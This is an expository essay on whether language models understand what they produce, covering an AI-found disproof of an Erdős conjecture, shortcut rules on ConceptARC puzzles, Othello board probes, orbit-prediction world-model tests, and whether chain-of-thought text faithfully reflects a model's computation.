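In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its reasoning models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014, a tiny gain that does not shrink as *n* grows. The proof replaces the arithmetic behind the grid with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory, a field that hardly anyone had expected to help. The exact growth rate is still unknown.

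Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, so readers don't have to take OpenAI's word that it is correct. Some other details come only from OpenAI, which says the model is general-purpose and was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. The company had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems and announced this success, which shows that the model can produce such a result but not how often it does. Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, called it the only interesting result that AI had produced autonomously so far. In the companion paper, Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered with "a moderated yes".

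How strongly this supports a claim of understanding depends on the account of meaning. If the meaning of "number field" is its role in inference, then a long, correct and original argument about number fields is about the strongest behavioural evidence possible. It is not evidence either way on whether the model could recognise a coconut. It also doesn't refute the 2020 argument, which isn't about systems trained with rewards. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems only produce "haphazard" combinations of what they were trained on.

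### Hidden data, the burden of proof and the reader

Bender had replied to this kind of evidence a year earlier, in a public debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. According to Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she argued that putting text in and getting text out may look like reasoning, but actually tests how closely the system models its training data. She said that the claim that a language model understands is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence, and the data needed to check it must not be hidden.

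The point about hidden data is a good one for exam questions, which may well be in the training text with their answers, but it is weaker for the unit distance problem. Mathematicians had worked on that problem for decades and would presumably have noticed a published proof. The training data probably did contain the number theory used in the proof, since specialists already knew it.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, hypothesizes that a model may use such ingredients for "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the model has absorbed so many examples of the steps in arguments that it can assemble a plausible new one. He doesn't deny that the results are impressive, but he thinks people are too quick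 to accept a flattering explanation of them.

Mathematicians also learn what a proof looks like from other people's proofs, so the hypothesis needs to predict some difference between them and models. It might predict that retrieval breaks down on problems that need many more steps than the examples did. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were wrong, that they came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He may be right, but he works for the company that makes those models, and he said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

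Who bears the burden of proof depends on the claim. It would be extraordinary if a chatbot had a mental life like ours, but it seems much less extraordinary that a system which proves theorems about prime numbers has some grasp of what follows from being prime. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) start from the opposite default to Bender's. They cite Harnad's example of a lifelong pen-pal. You wouldn't need to see the pen-pal to conclude that they had a mind, so it would be arbitrary to withdraw that conclusion on learning that they were a machine. But Grzankowski and colleagues accept that very simple chatbots have fooled people too, and that further evidence can overturn the first impression.

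Bender also argued that a chatbot's output makes sense only because readers make sense of it. That doesn't explain a correct proof very well. A generous reader can fill small gaps in an argument, but can't turn a bad argument into a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture.

Bubeck's position in the debate was surprisingly close to Bender's on some points. He said that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder" and that benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, don't show it. He thought you can only judge it by questioning the system and seeing how deep it can go. He also suggested asking whether a chatbot has helped *you* understand something. That is a sensible question for a customer, but it doesn't test whether the chatbot itself understands, since telescopes have also helped people understand a great deal.

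### Right answers from the wrong rule

A system can also pass a test in a way the test's designers didn't intend. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in three reasoning models' answers to ConceptARC, a collection of 480 puzzles about simple ideas like "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked each model for the rule in words as well as the finished grid, then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

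In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead produced a rule that sorts the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removes the first two. The colours had numbers only because the models received the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

| | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
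|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

In these trials, the models could run Python code, and o3 was slightly more accurate than people. But for more than a quarter of its correct grids, the rule it gave did not capture the idea the puzzle was testing. A high score can therefore overstate how well a model has grasped the ideas behind a test.

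The comparison with people is less secure than it looks in the table. About 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. People also saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't have used the colour numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts with digits. They tested only models from 2025.

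Accuracy can also understate how well a model has identified the rule behind a puzzle. When the models received pictures instead of digits, o3 produced the right grid for 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often found the rule but failed to produce the right grid, partly because they got the grid size wrong.

Testing a rule on more grids is one way to catch a shortcut. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles of the same kind, each with ten test grids, and tested several models with openly available parameters. The most accurate, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A system that had found the rules should do better. However, if a model had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid,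 it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. A result near 24% would therefore suggest that the model has a reliable method for some of the puzzles and not for others. Some of the failures may also be slips, since a single wrong cell makes the whole grid count as wrong.

Grzankowski and colleagues use the term "the robustness strategy" for inferring from uneven results that a model lacks an ability. They accept this inference in principle. If a pupil does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the teacher should suspect that the pupil memorised the answers. But they warn that a model can have an ability and still fail to show it. Language models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", for example, because they receive text as tokens rather than letters, which is a limit on their input more than on their ability to count.

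People also make predictable mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother, and models have given it even when the question said that the surgeon was a man. The Moses mistake doesn't show that people can't read. The comparison with models is fair, but it works best for isolated errors. The more often a model's success depends on a shortcut, the less its errors look like lapses in an ability it otherwise has.

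### "It was only trained to predict text"

Someone may grant that a model performs well but argue that its training to predict text explains this, so there is no need to suppose that it understands anything. Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, point out that this inference works only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting the one from training means rejecting the one from understanding, and if the explanation from training is the better one.

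Critics of the text extrusion view doubt that prediction and reasoning are usually competing explanations. A system can predict what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by drawing the conclusion, just as it can predict the end of a sum by adding. Training might fail to produce either ability, but nothing about the training objective makes that failure inevitable. Claiming otherwise would be like arguing that a pupil can't have learned any chemistry because she was only studying to pass the exam.

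The explanations do seem to compete in some cases. If a model writes that it feels lonely, the many descriptions of loneliness in its training data plausibly explain the sentence completely, without any real feeling. A system can write convincingly about loneliness without being lonely. Addition is different because a system that writes correct sums must have some way of getting them right.

The explanation based on training is simpler because it doesn't assume any mental abilities. But it explains very little, because one can say of any output, right or wrong, that the model was predicting the next token. The hypothesis that a model can work out what other people believe is more useful, because it predicts success on new stories about mistaken beliefs, not just on the famous ones. The hypothesis that it matches superficial patterns predicts failure when someone changes the details. Both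 hypotheses are consistent with the same training objective, so knowing the objective isn't enough to choose between them.

This part of the argument seems right, but it also constrains anyone who wants to credit models with understanding. If the hypothesis of understanding is better because it makes predictions, then failed predictions must count against it. Uneven results like those on the ConceptARC puzzles therefore matter a good deal, and a defender can't explain all of them away as lapses.

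Another version of the inference holds that understanding is impossible for the system, not just unnecessary as an explanation, because it has the wrong kind of history. Grzankowski and colleagues find this version in the 2021 parrots paper, which denies that generated text is grounded in any model of the world or of the reader's mind. They reply that a network might learn to represent these things while being trained to predict text or satisfy human raters, and that it is hard to prove that it hasn't. Researchers can at least look for a model of the world in the network.

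### Reading and changing a board inside a network

In this debate, a network has a model of some part of the world if its internal activity tracks the state of that part and its output depends on that record. The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then turns the trapped discs over, so the colours on the board keep changing. To know which moves are legal, you have to know the current colour of every relevant disc.

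In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The training text contained only the names of the squares in the order of play, such as "E3", with no rules and no picture of a board. The move the network rated most likely was illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions. Memorisation can hardly explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still did almost as well on those games.

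They then trained probes to predict, from the network's internal activity, whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on a network with random parameters, so most of this information came from training.

A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. You could work out from the wear on someone's shoes where they have been walking, although the wear doesn't guide their steps. To find out whether the network used its record of the board, Li and colleagues changed the record. They

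1. ran the network on the moves of a game,
2. altered its internal activity until the probe read one disc as having the opposite colour, and
3. let the network finish its computation and predict the next move.

The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which shows that it used its record of the board to make them. Scored against the moves that would be legal on the altered board, the network made about 2.7 errors per position without the intervention and about 0.1 with it. The intervention also worked for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, so the network can't have been recalling similar games.

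Li's best probes were fairly complicated, which raised the suspicion that they were computing part of the board state themselves instead of just reading it from the network. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that much simpler probes were enough, because the network had recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. The researchers could also change the predicted moves by changing this record.

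These experiments refute the idea that a network trained to predict strings can never acquire a model of what the strings describe. They don't show that a chatbot has a model of bears or railways. An Othello board has 64 squares, the list of moves determines its state completely, and the network was trained on 20 million games. Ordinary text gives a much less complete account of a much larger world. The network also learned only structure, in Newman's sense. If the same strings had recorded people swapping coats in a theatre according to equivalent rules, the internal record would have been the same.

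### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Guerzhoy compared the octopus to early astronomers but left open which sort of theory a real network would learn. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on data very like the astronomers'. They simulated ten million solar systems, gave the network the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals, and trained it to predict the next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems outside its training data.

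They then asked whether it had gone from Kepler to Newton. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the orbits accurately, while Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²

Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further, to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. A network that already worked with something like Newton's state of the system should have learned this easily, but its force predictions were poor. The researchers also used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. Each of five samples of solar systems produced a different formula, and all five were nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct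 law every time.

So a system can predict extremely well and still have no general theory of what it predicts, which is a problem for anyone who infers a world model from accurate predictions alone. But this is a rather harsh test of whether the network had learned what it could from the orbits. The path of a light planet around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, but the force on the planet does, so the training data may have contained very little information about that mass. That doesn't explain the missing distance, since the network had received the positions of the planet and the sun.

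The researchers ran a related test on Othello. They gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labelled games, and looked at the labels it predicted for other games. If it thinks in terms of boards, so to speak, two games that have reached the same board should get the same label, and games with different boards should often get different ones. In outline, the two measures are

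- respecting the board = how often the labels agree, when the boards are the same
- distinguishing the board = how often the labels differ, when the boards are different

After training on Othello, a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) scored 0.70 at treating identical boards alike and 0.62 at telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer that had never seen a game scored 0.71 and 0.84. Four other types of network got better at the first task after training, but all five got worse at the second.

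One reason seems to be that the networks treat boards with the same legal moves as alike. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still left the legal moves correct. It had recovered enough of the board to predict legal moves, which was its original training task.

This result and Li's can both be true. Li's interventions show that the network's record of the board affects which moves it predicts. The later tests show that a network doesn't necessarily use such a record when it has to learn something new from a few examples. Similarly, many people can drive home without thinking but can't draw a map of the route. The networks may also have differed in quality. Vafa and colleagues report in one place that about 90% of their network's first choices were legal, and in another that nearly 100% were.

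A model of the world can therefore be more or less complete, and more or less available for new purposes. On this evidence, the 2021 denial of *any* model is too strong, but saying that a network "has a world model" can also imply far more than a particular experiment supports. For example, a network that tracks an Othello board well enough to make legal moves may not be able to determine which side has more discs.

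These were small networks built for one task. Mondorf and colleagues examined the internal activity of much larger reasoning models as they worked on the ConceptARC puzzles. They found that this activity clustered mostly by what the solver had to do to the objects, such as recolour, remove or move them, rather than by the ideas the puzzles were supposed to test, such as "inside and outside". Puzzles about moving things often clustered together even when their rules and settings were quite different.

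This counts against the view that the models only respond to the surface of each puzzle. As in the Othello result, the models' activity seems to be organised more around what the answer requires than around how a person would describe the situation. But clusters, like probe readings, don't show that the model uses the distinction. Showing that requires an intervention, or tracing the computation step by step, as researchers at Anthropic have done for parts of the computation in Claude models.

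### Whether an internal state can be a meaning

Bender and Koller anticipated the appeal to internal states. In 2020 they accepted that a network's internal representations capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but they called similarity a weak reflection of actual meaning. They wrote that the representations aren't standing meanings, because they lack an interpretation, and aren't communicative intents, because they aren't sufficient for things like building a coconut catapult.

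The concession is larger now than it was in 2020, when the main evidence was that words with related meanings had similar representations. A model's internal record of an Othello board is more than that, because it represents a particular situation, can be right or wrong about it, and changes the model's output when edited. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the record is a good candidate for a state whose function is to carry information about the game, because training kept it for its usefulness in predicting legal moves.

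Sceptics and defenders still disagree about whether such a state has an interpretation of the kind Bender and Koller require. A sceptic can say that the researchers supplied the interpretation, because they knew about Othello and labelled the squares for the probe. Without them, the activity would be a pattern of numbers that could just as well be about coats. A defender can answer that the researchers discovered the connection rather than inventing it, since arbitrary labels wouldn't have let them predict how the moves would change. That is a good answer about structure but a weaker one about reference, because an interpretation in terms of coats would have passed the same test. To connect the state with actual discs, the defender has to point to the people who play the game and write down the moves, or give the network a camera.

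A record of a board isn't an aim, so finding one in a network doesn't show that the network intends to tell anyone anything. Bender and Koller are clearly right about this. But the reason they gave was that the representations aren't enough to build a catapult, which is a prediction about ability and could turn out to be false. Suppose A sent her instructions to a current model connected to a robot arm, with rope and coconuts next to it, and the catapult worked. Bender and Koller could still deny that the model meant anything by its replies, but they would need a different reason.

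## What would make reasoning text an account of thought

A current model would probably write out some reasoning before it answered A about her catapult, such as "The rope is short, so the arm should be short too." A reader would naturally take this as the reason the design has a short arm. Whether it was the reason is a separate question from whether the model knows what a rope is, though the phrase "chain of thought" suggests an answer to both.

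### Five properties

Someone who calls reasoning text an account of thought may mean it has any of five properties. In the examples below, a model multiplies 347 by 28 or recommends a hotel.

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | A human reader can follow the text | "347 × 20 = 6940, 347 × 8 = 2776" has it |
| Used | Changing the content changes the answer | The same text has it if changing 2776 to 2786 turns the answer into 9726 |
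| Faithful | The text states what in fact produced the answer | "I'll work this out in two parts" lacks it if the network had simply stored 9716 |
| Complete | The text leaves out nothing that made a difference | "Hotel A is cheap and near the station" lacks it if coming first on the list also counted |
| Meant | The writer intends to inform someone | "Note: I haven't checked the last figure" has it only if the model intends a reader to learn this |

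Reasoning text can be more or less legible. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that people who looked for errors in reasoning text found it too long and repetitive, and had trouble following it when a model corrected itself or branched off. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that even faithful text can be a poor guide to mistakes, because the reader still has to find the error.

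A model can also use text that isn't faithful. For example, it may copy a number into its next step even if the explanation around that number is misleading. A faithful report written after the model has reached its answer is not used, because it comes too late to affect that answer.

A full description of how a network produced one answer would list billions of multiplications, and nobody could read it, so the standard for a complete account has to depend on its purpose. The account in the hotel example is incomplete because someone choosing a hotel would want to know that the order of the list affected the answer.

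The notes people make while working out a problem often lack the last property, the intent to inform. Someone who scribbles "carry 5" in a margin isn't trying to inform anyone, except perhaps herself a few seconds later. Her teacher can still use the note to learn a lot about how she did the sum.

### Naming a program part after what one hopes it does

Bender and Inie connect their objection to cognitive terms such as "chain of thought" with a 1976 warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent". He said the researcher should call it "G0034" instead and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. McDermott called such hopeful names "wishful mnemonics".

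McDermott's test works well on reasoning text. Suppose everyone called the text before the answer G0034. "Models solve more problems when they produce G0034 first" would still be a finding, and so would "Changing a number in G0034 changes the answer". "G0034 is what the model was thinking" would look like a claim that needs evidence. But the new name wouldn't be evidence against that claim, and McDermott's own wording allows a researcher to show that the original name was justified.

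Bender and Inie recommend talking about what people use a system for, so that a model is "good for" something rather than "good at" it. By their advice, reasoning text could be described as "text that people use to check answers", which has the advantage of prompting readers to ask whether it helps people do that.

Jessica, a computer scientist who blogs under her first name, makes a similar argument in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*. She writes that there was no good reason to call this text reasoning, "other than that's what we wish we could see", and proposes "fake thinking trace" or "human pleaser" instead. These names fail McDermott's test too, because "fake" also needs evidence. Jessica finds it unscientific simply to declare that only humans can reason. She quotes John McCarthy, who in 1983 defended using mental words for machines when they convey something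 that would be less convenient to say another way. "The program is trying to reconnect" probably qualifies. The case for "chain of thought" is weaker, because "the text before the answer" is nearly as short.

Comparing models with people has also been productive. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026) measures how common the comparison is in research abstracts. It hides the word for the system in a sentence and uses a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" fits the gap better than "it". In the main archive of computational linguistics, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fits better rose from 5% to 11% between 2007 and 2022. The measure is rough because it depends on one model's pronoun predictions.

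Ibrahim and Cheng credit human comparisons with advances such as the discovery that models do better when prompted to work step by step. But they argue that these comparisons also led researchers to assume that a model has to reason in human language. One alternative is to pass the network's internal state straight to the next step without turning it into a token. They want researchers to pursue both this and reasoning in human language. The alternative, however, leaves no text to read for anyone who hopes to inspect how a model reached its answer.

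### From no intent to no account

The text extrusion view suggests an argument that reasoning text can't be an account at all. Bender and Inie don't set it out in steps, but it would go roughly like this:

1. A language model has no communicative intent.
2. Text that nobody produced with communicative intent means nothing.
3. Text that means nothing can't be an account of how an answer came about.

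Philosophers who explain meaning by reference or role reject the second premise, and some question the first. Even if both are true, the conclusion depends on what "account" means in the third. If giving an account means telling somebody something, the argument works. Bender and Inie have a similar reason for objecting to saying that a chatbot "told" someone something. They think the word implies an ability to understand communication and a desire to take part in it. If an account is anything that lets a reader find out how the answer came about, the third premise is false.

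Grice's idea of natural meaning explains why. Spots can mean measles, although nobody intends anything by them. Unlike ordinary meaning, natural meaning can't be false. If the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. By contrast, three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken and half the seats are empty. Natural meaning therefore needs an actual connection between the sign and the fact. A thermometer indicates the temperature of a room as long as the height of the liquid depends on it. If the liquid gets stuck at 20 degrees, nobody can learn the temperature from the thermometer.

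A program's log is closer to reasoning text because it consists of words. Suppose it contains the line "14:02 Connection failed". The line is informative because the program prints it only when a connection fails. A defender of the argument could reply that the log does have intent behind it, since a programmer wrote those words to inform people. She did, but she had no intentions about that particular connection. If she had put the print instruction in the wrong place, so that the program printed the line every minute, her intention would have been the same and the log would have been useless.

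Reasoning text therefore doesn't have to be meant to carry evidence about the computation, but it does need a reliable link to it. How much a reader can learn depends on how much more often the text appears with one kind of computation than with another. Suppose a model may have reached 9716 either by calculating or by recalling it, and it writes out the two partial products first. Then

odds that it calculated, after reading = odds before reading × P(text if it calculates) ÷ P(text if it recalls)

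If the model was equally likely to have calculated the answer or recalled it, and it writes those lines 90% of the time in both cases, the odds stay even after we see them. The working is correct and easy to follow, but it gives no information about where the answer came from. If the model writes the lines 90% of the time when it calculates and 10% of the time when it recalls, seeing them raises the odds that it calculated to 9 to 1. The formula has no term for anyone's intentions.

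For the text to be an account, the link also has to match what the words ordinarily mean. If a model wrote "Wait" mostly on hard problems, the word would be good evidence of difficulty, but it wouldn't state that the problem was hard. A speaker whose voice shakes as he says "I'm perfectly calm" gives reliable evidence that he isn't. A programmer makes sure that a log's words match the events, but nobody does this for reasoning text, so any match has to come from training.

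### Working on a whiteboard

The way a model uses its reasoning text gives one reason to doubt that the words match the model's thinking. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) ask the reader to imagine being alone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds you lose all memory of what you have done. In between, you can read the board and add one word. You would probably write down intermediate results, leave out most of the calculation, and use abbreviations that only you understand. Someone who came in and read the board could easily misinterpret it.

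A language model is in a similar position, because all it carries from one step to the next is the text so far and some internal results, stored to save time, that it could recompute from that text. Levy and colleagues therefore call the reasoning text a "state", meaning the information a process needs to continue, as opposed to a log, which records what has already happened. This is a fair objection to comparing reasoning text to a log, because programmers design a log to describe the process, whereas reasoning text may describe it only as a by-product of helping the model continue.

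Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It can work out each number from the earlier ones:

42 = (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1)

The program needs the earlier numbers, but few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of 42. Another program could write only every second number and still produce 42, so its text would be even less complete. A third could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract it again when reading the number back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader who took these numbers at face value would misunderstand all of them.

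The example shows that text can be used without being faithful or complete. Levy and colleagues go further and conclude that the reasoning text of language models is not a faithful explanation, but they rely on other researchers' experiments for this. They also point out that several different computations could write the same numbers. You can't tell these computations apart by reading the numbers, but you can learn more by changing one. Suppose three programs normally write the same sequence, and you replace 14 with 15 before each computes the next number. The program that uses the sum above will write 44. The one that multiplies the last number by a factor depending on its position, here 3, will write 45. The one that works from the position alone will still write 42.

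Language models may tend to use words in their ordinary sense. As Levy and colleagues point out, they learn from an enormous amount of text in which people use words this way, and an elaborate private code would go against that training. But the same tokens would then have to both advance the computation and describe it to a reader, and the best wording for one purpose may be bad for the other. Which influence is stronger probably varies between models and tasks.

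### Understanding without a true account

A system that understands what it is doing may still not give a true account of it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that even people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices.

In one study, researchers posing as consumer surveyors asked passers-by to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. According to a popular account, *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare add that people gave various other reasons, and that nearly all of them denied any effect of position when asked about it directly.

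These people understood stockings and the question, but their explanations left out a large influence on their choices. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation infer a plausible cause for their choice rather than observe the actual one.

The study can be read more narrowly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a reply in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might correctly report that the right-hand pair seemed finer to her without knowing why it did. On this reading, her account could be faithful but incomplete.

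Fyshe argues in *Unreliable narrators* that when people think out loud, we can usually assume their words match their thoughts, but that we can't assume this about models. The stockings study doesn't refute her, because the shoppers were explaining a choice they had already made. Reasoning text comes before the answer, so its timing is more like that of thinking out loud. But a model has also learned from a huge number of human explanations what a plausible reason looks like, and the same knowledge seems to have misled the shoppers.

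Understanding and giving a true account can therefore occur in any combination:

| | True account | False or misleading account |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands** | A pupil who writes down the working she used | A shopper who explains her choice by the knit of identical stockings |
| **Doesn't understand** | A calculator that prints its intermediate results | A recorded message that blames every wait on "unusually high demand" |

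A language model could belong in any of the four cells, and perhaps in different cells for different tasks. The proof about unit distances is evidence that a model belongs in the top row, at least if understanding a mathematical term means knowing its role in inference. It isn't evidence about the column, because mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, and published proofs usually leave out the false starts.

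### What readers think they see

Psychologists can test the claim that readers supply the coherence, one of the four claims people make by calling a model a text extruder. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in reasoning text depend on which. They took 15 simple maths problems and the reasoning text that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote for each. Then they

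1. picked a target sentence,
2. deleted one earlier sentence and left everything else in place, and
3. had the model write the target sentence again, with the random draw switched off.

If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, the target depended on the deleted sentence. Another language model judged the meanings, and the researchers checked 200 of its judgments by hand.

Eighty native English speakers with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Every question marked four earlier sentences, only one of which the target sentence depended on. It also included the start of the sentence the model wrote without that earlier sentence. Participants got 29% right on average, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and the best score was 48%. Neither a background in science or engineering nor taking longer over a question made a significant difference. On the 25 questions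 where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence gives the length of a sprint. The target depended on the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although another earlier sentence, which repeats the problem's figures, including the 60 metres, seems the more obvious source. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began to work out something else first.

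This is good evidence that readers can't tell how a model will continue if a sentence is deleted, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model got its answer. The 60 metres also appear in the problem itself, so deleting the obvious sentence may change nothing even if the model normally takes the figure from that sentence. A change to the next sentence can also leave the rest of the solution much the same. The researchers treat success on their test as necessary for understanding the text as an explanation, but someone could follow James's sum and still fail the test.

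People did much better on DeepSeek-R1's text (37.8% right, well above chance) than on Qwen-3's (20.9%, below chance). The overall figure of 29% averages these two results. With only about 25 questions for each model, some of the gap may come from the particular questions.

The result is mixed for the text extrusion view. Readers saw connections that the deletions did not confirm, as Bender would expect. But the sentences also had real connections that most readers missed, so readers' mistakes about coherence don't show that the text has none of its own. Every deleted sentence came at least two sentences before the target, so a program that looked only at the last few words could not have produced these effects.

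Readers who misjudge how a model reached its answer might still use the reasoning text to judge whether the answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and asked whether each answer was right. Four were correct and four were incorrect, and the problems were probably too hard for the participants. There were five groups of 25 people, which saw different kinds of explanation or none.

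| | Answer only | Answer and reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct answers | 60.9% | 76.0% |
| Accepted wrong answers | about 53% | about 55% |
| Judged correctly overall | 53.8% | 60.4% |

(The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the other two rows.) Palod and colleagues call reasoning text "persuasive but not informative", and write that it makes people accept answers whether or not the answers are correct. Their numbers don't fit this description very well, because acceptance rose by about 15 percentage points for correct answers and only about 2 for wrong ones. But each group made only about 200 judgments, so a difference of this size in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance. The study doesn't establish whether the text helped, but it does show that readers who had the full text still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

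Another group saw arguments for and against each answer, which a model had written afterwards. This group was also right 60.4% of the time but accepted fewer answers overall. The arguments didn't record how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answers, so text can help people judge an answer without being a faithful account of how the model reached it.

### What a parrot can't do with its own words

A separate question is whether the process that produces reasoning text deserves to be called reasoning, whatever the text reveals about it. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, think it does. They accept that "stochastic parrot" suited earlier language models, but argue that reasoning models can gain information from their own output, which parrots can't. For example, a model that has written 6940 and 2776 can add them, or correct either number if it detects an error.

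In an ordinary sense, a model gets something from its own writing that it didn't have before, even though everything it writes comes from the question, its parameters and some random draws. The same is true of someone doing a long multiplication on paper. The product already follows from the two numbers, but she doesn't know it until she has done the work.

Kempt and Lavie hold that reasoning can be purely a matter of behaviour, and that understanding and intention are useful but not required. They compare it to people who learn a method by imitation and get correct results without grasping its principles. On this view, imitating the steps of reasoning well enough amounts to reasoning. This is more plausible than it may sound, because simulating some activities, such as addition, gives the same result as doing them. Kempt and Lavie also accept that reasoning by imitation is brittle, since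 a model without common sense can go badly wrong where a person wouldn't.

Kempt and Lavie make a good argument against the parrot comparison, but it supports only one of the five properties. If a model learns from its own output, its reasoning text is used, but the text doesn't have to be faithful. They don't claim that it is, and they find it implausible that the text puts the underlying computation into words for much of what current models do.

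Even the claim that a model uses its reasoning text needs evidence, because a longer text also gives the model more steps in which to compute. The model could benefit from those steps without using the content of what it wrote. Researchers can check for this by replacing the words and seeing whether the answer changes.

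## Whether the wording of reasoning text matters to the answer

Reasoning text may help a model because of its meaning, or only because the model gets more tokens before it answers. Levy and colleagues separate these ideas by calling the string of tokens "reasoning tokens" and reserving "reasoning text" for the same string as an English reader would understand it.

### Changing one number

Suppose a model has to multiply 47 by 36. It works out 47 × 30 = 1410 and 47 × 6 = 282, and is about to add them to get 1692. A researcher stops it there, changes 282 to 292, and lets it finish.

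| Text before the answer | Answer if only the number of tokens matters | Answer if the numbers in the text matter |
|---|---|---|
| 47 × 30 = 1410, 47 × 6 = 282 | 1692 | 1692 |
| 47 × 30 = 1410, 47 × 6 = 292 | 1692 | 1702 |
| A row of dots of the same length | 1692 | Often wrong |

If the model answers 1702, it used the number in the text. An answer of 1692 is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed that 47 × 6 isn't 292 and corrected the mistake. A harder multiplication, which the model can't do without written working, makes the test clearer.

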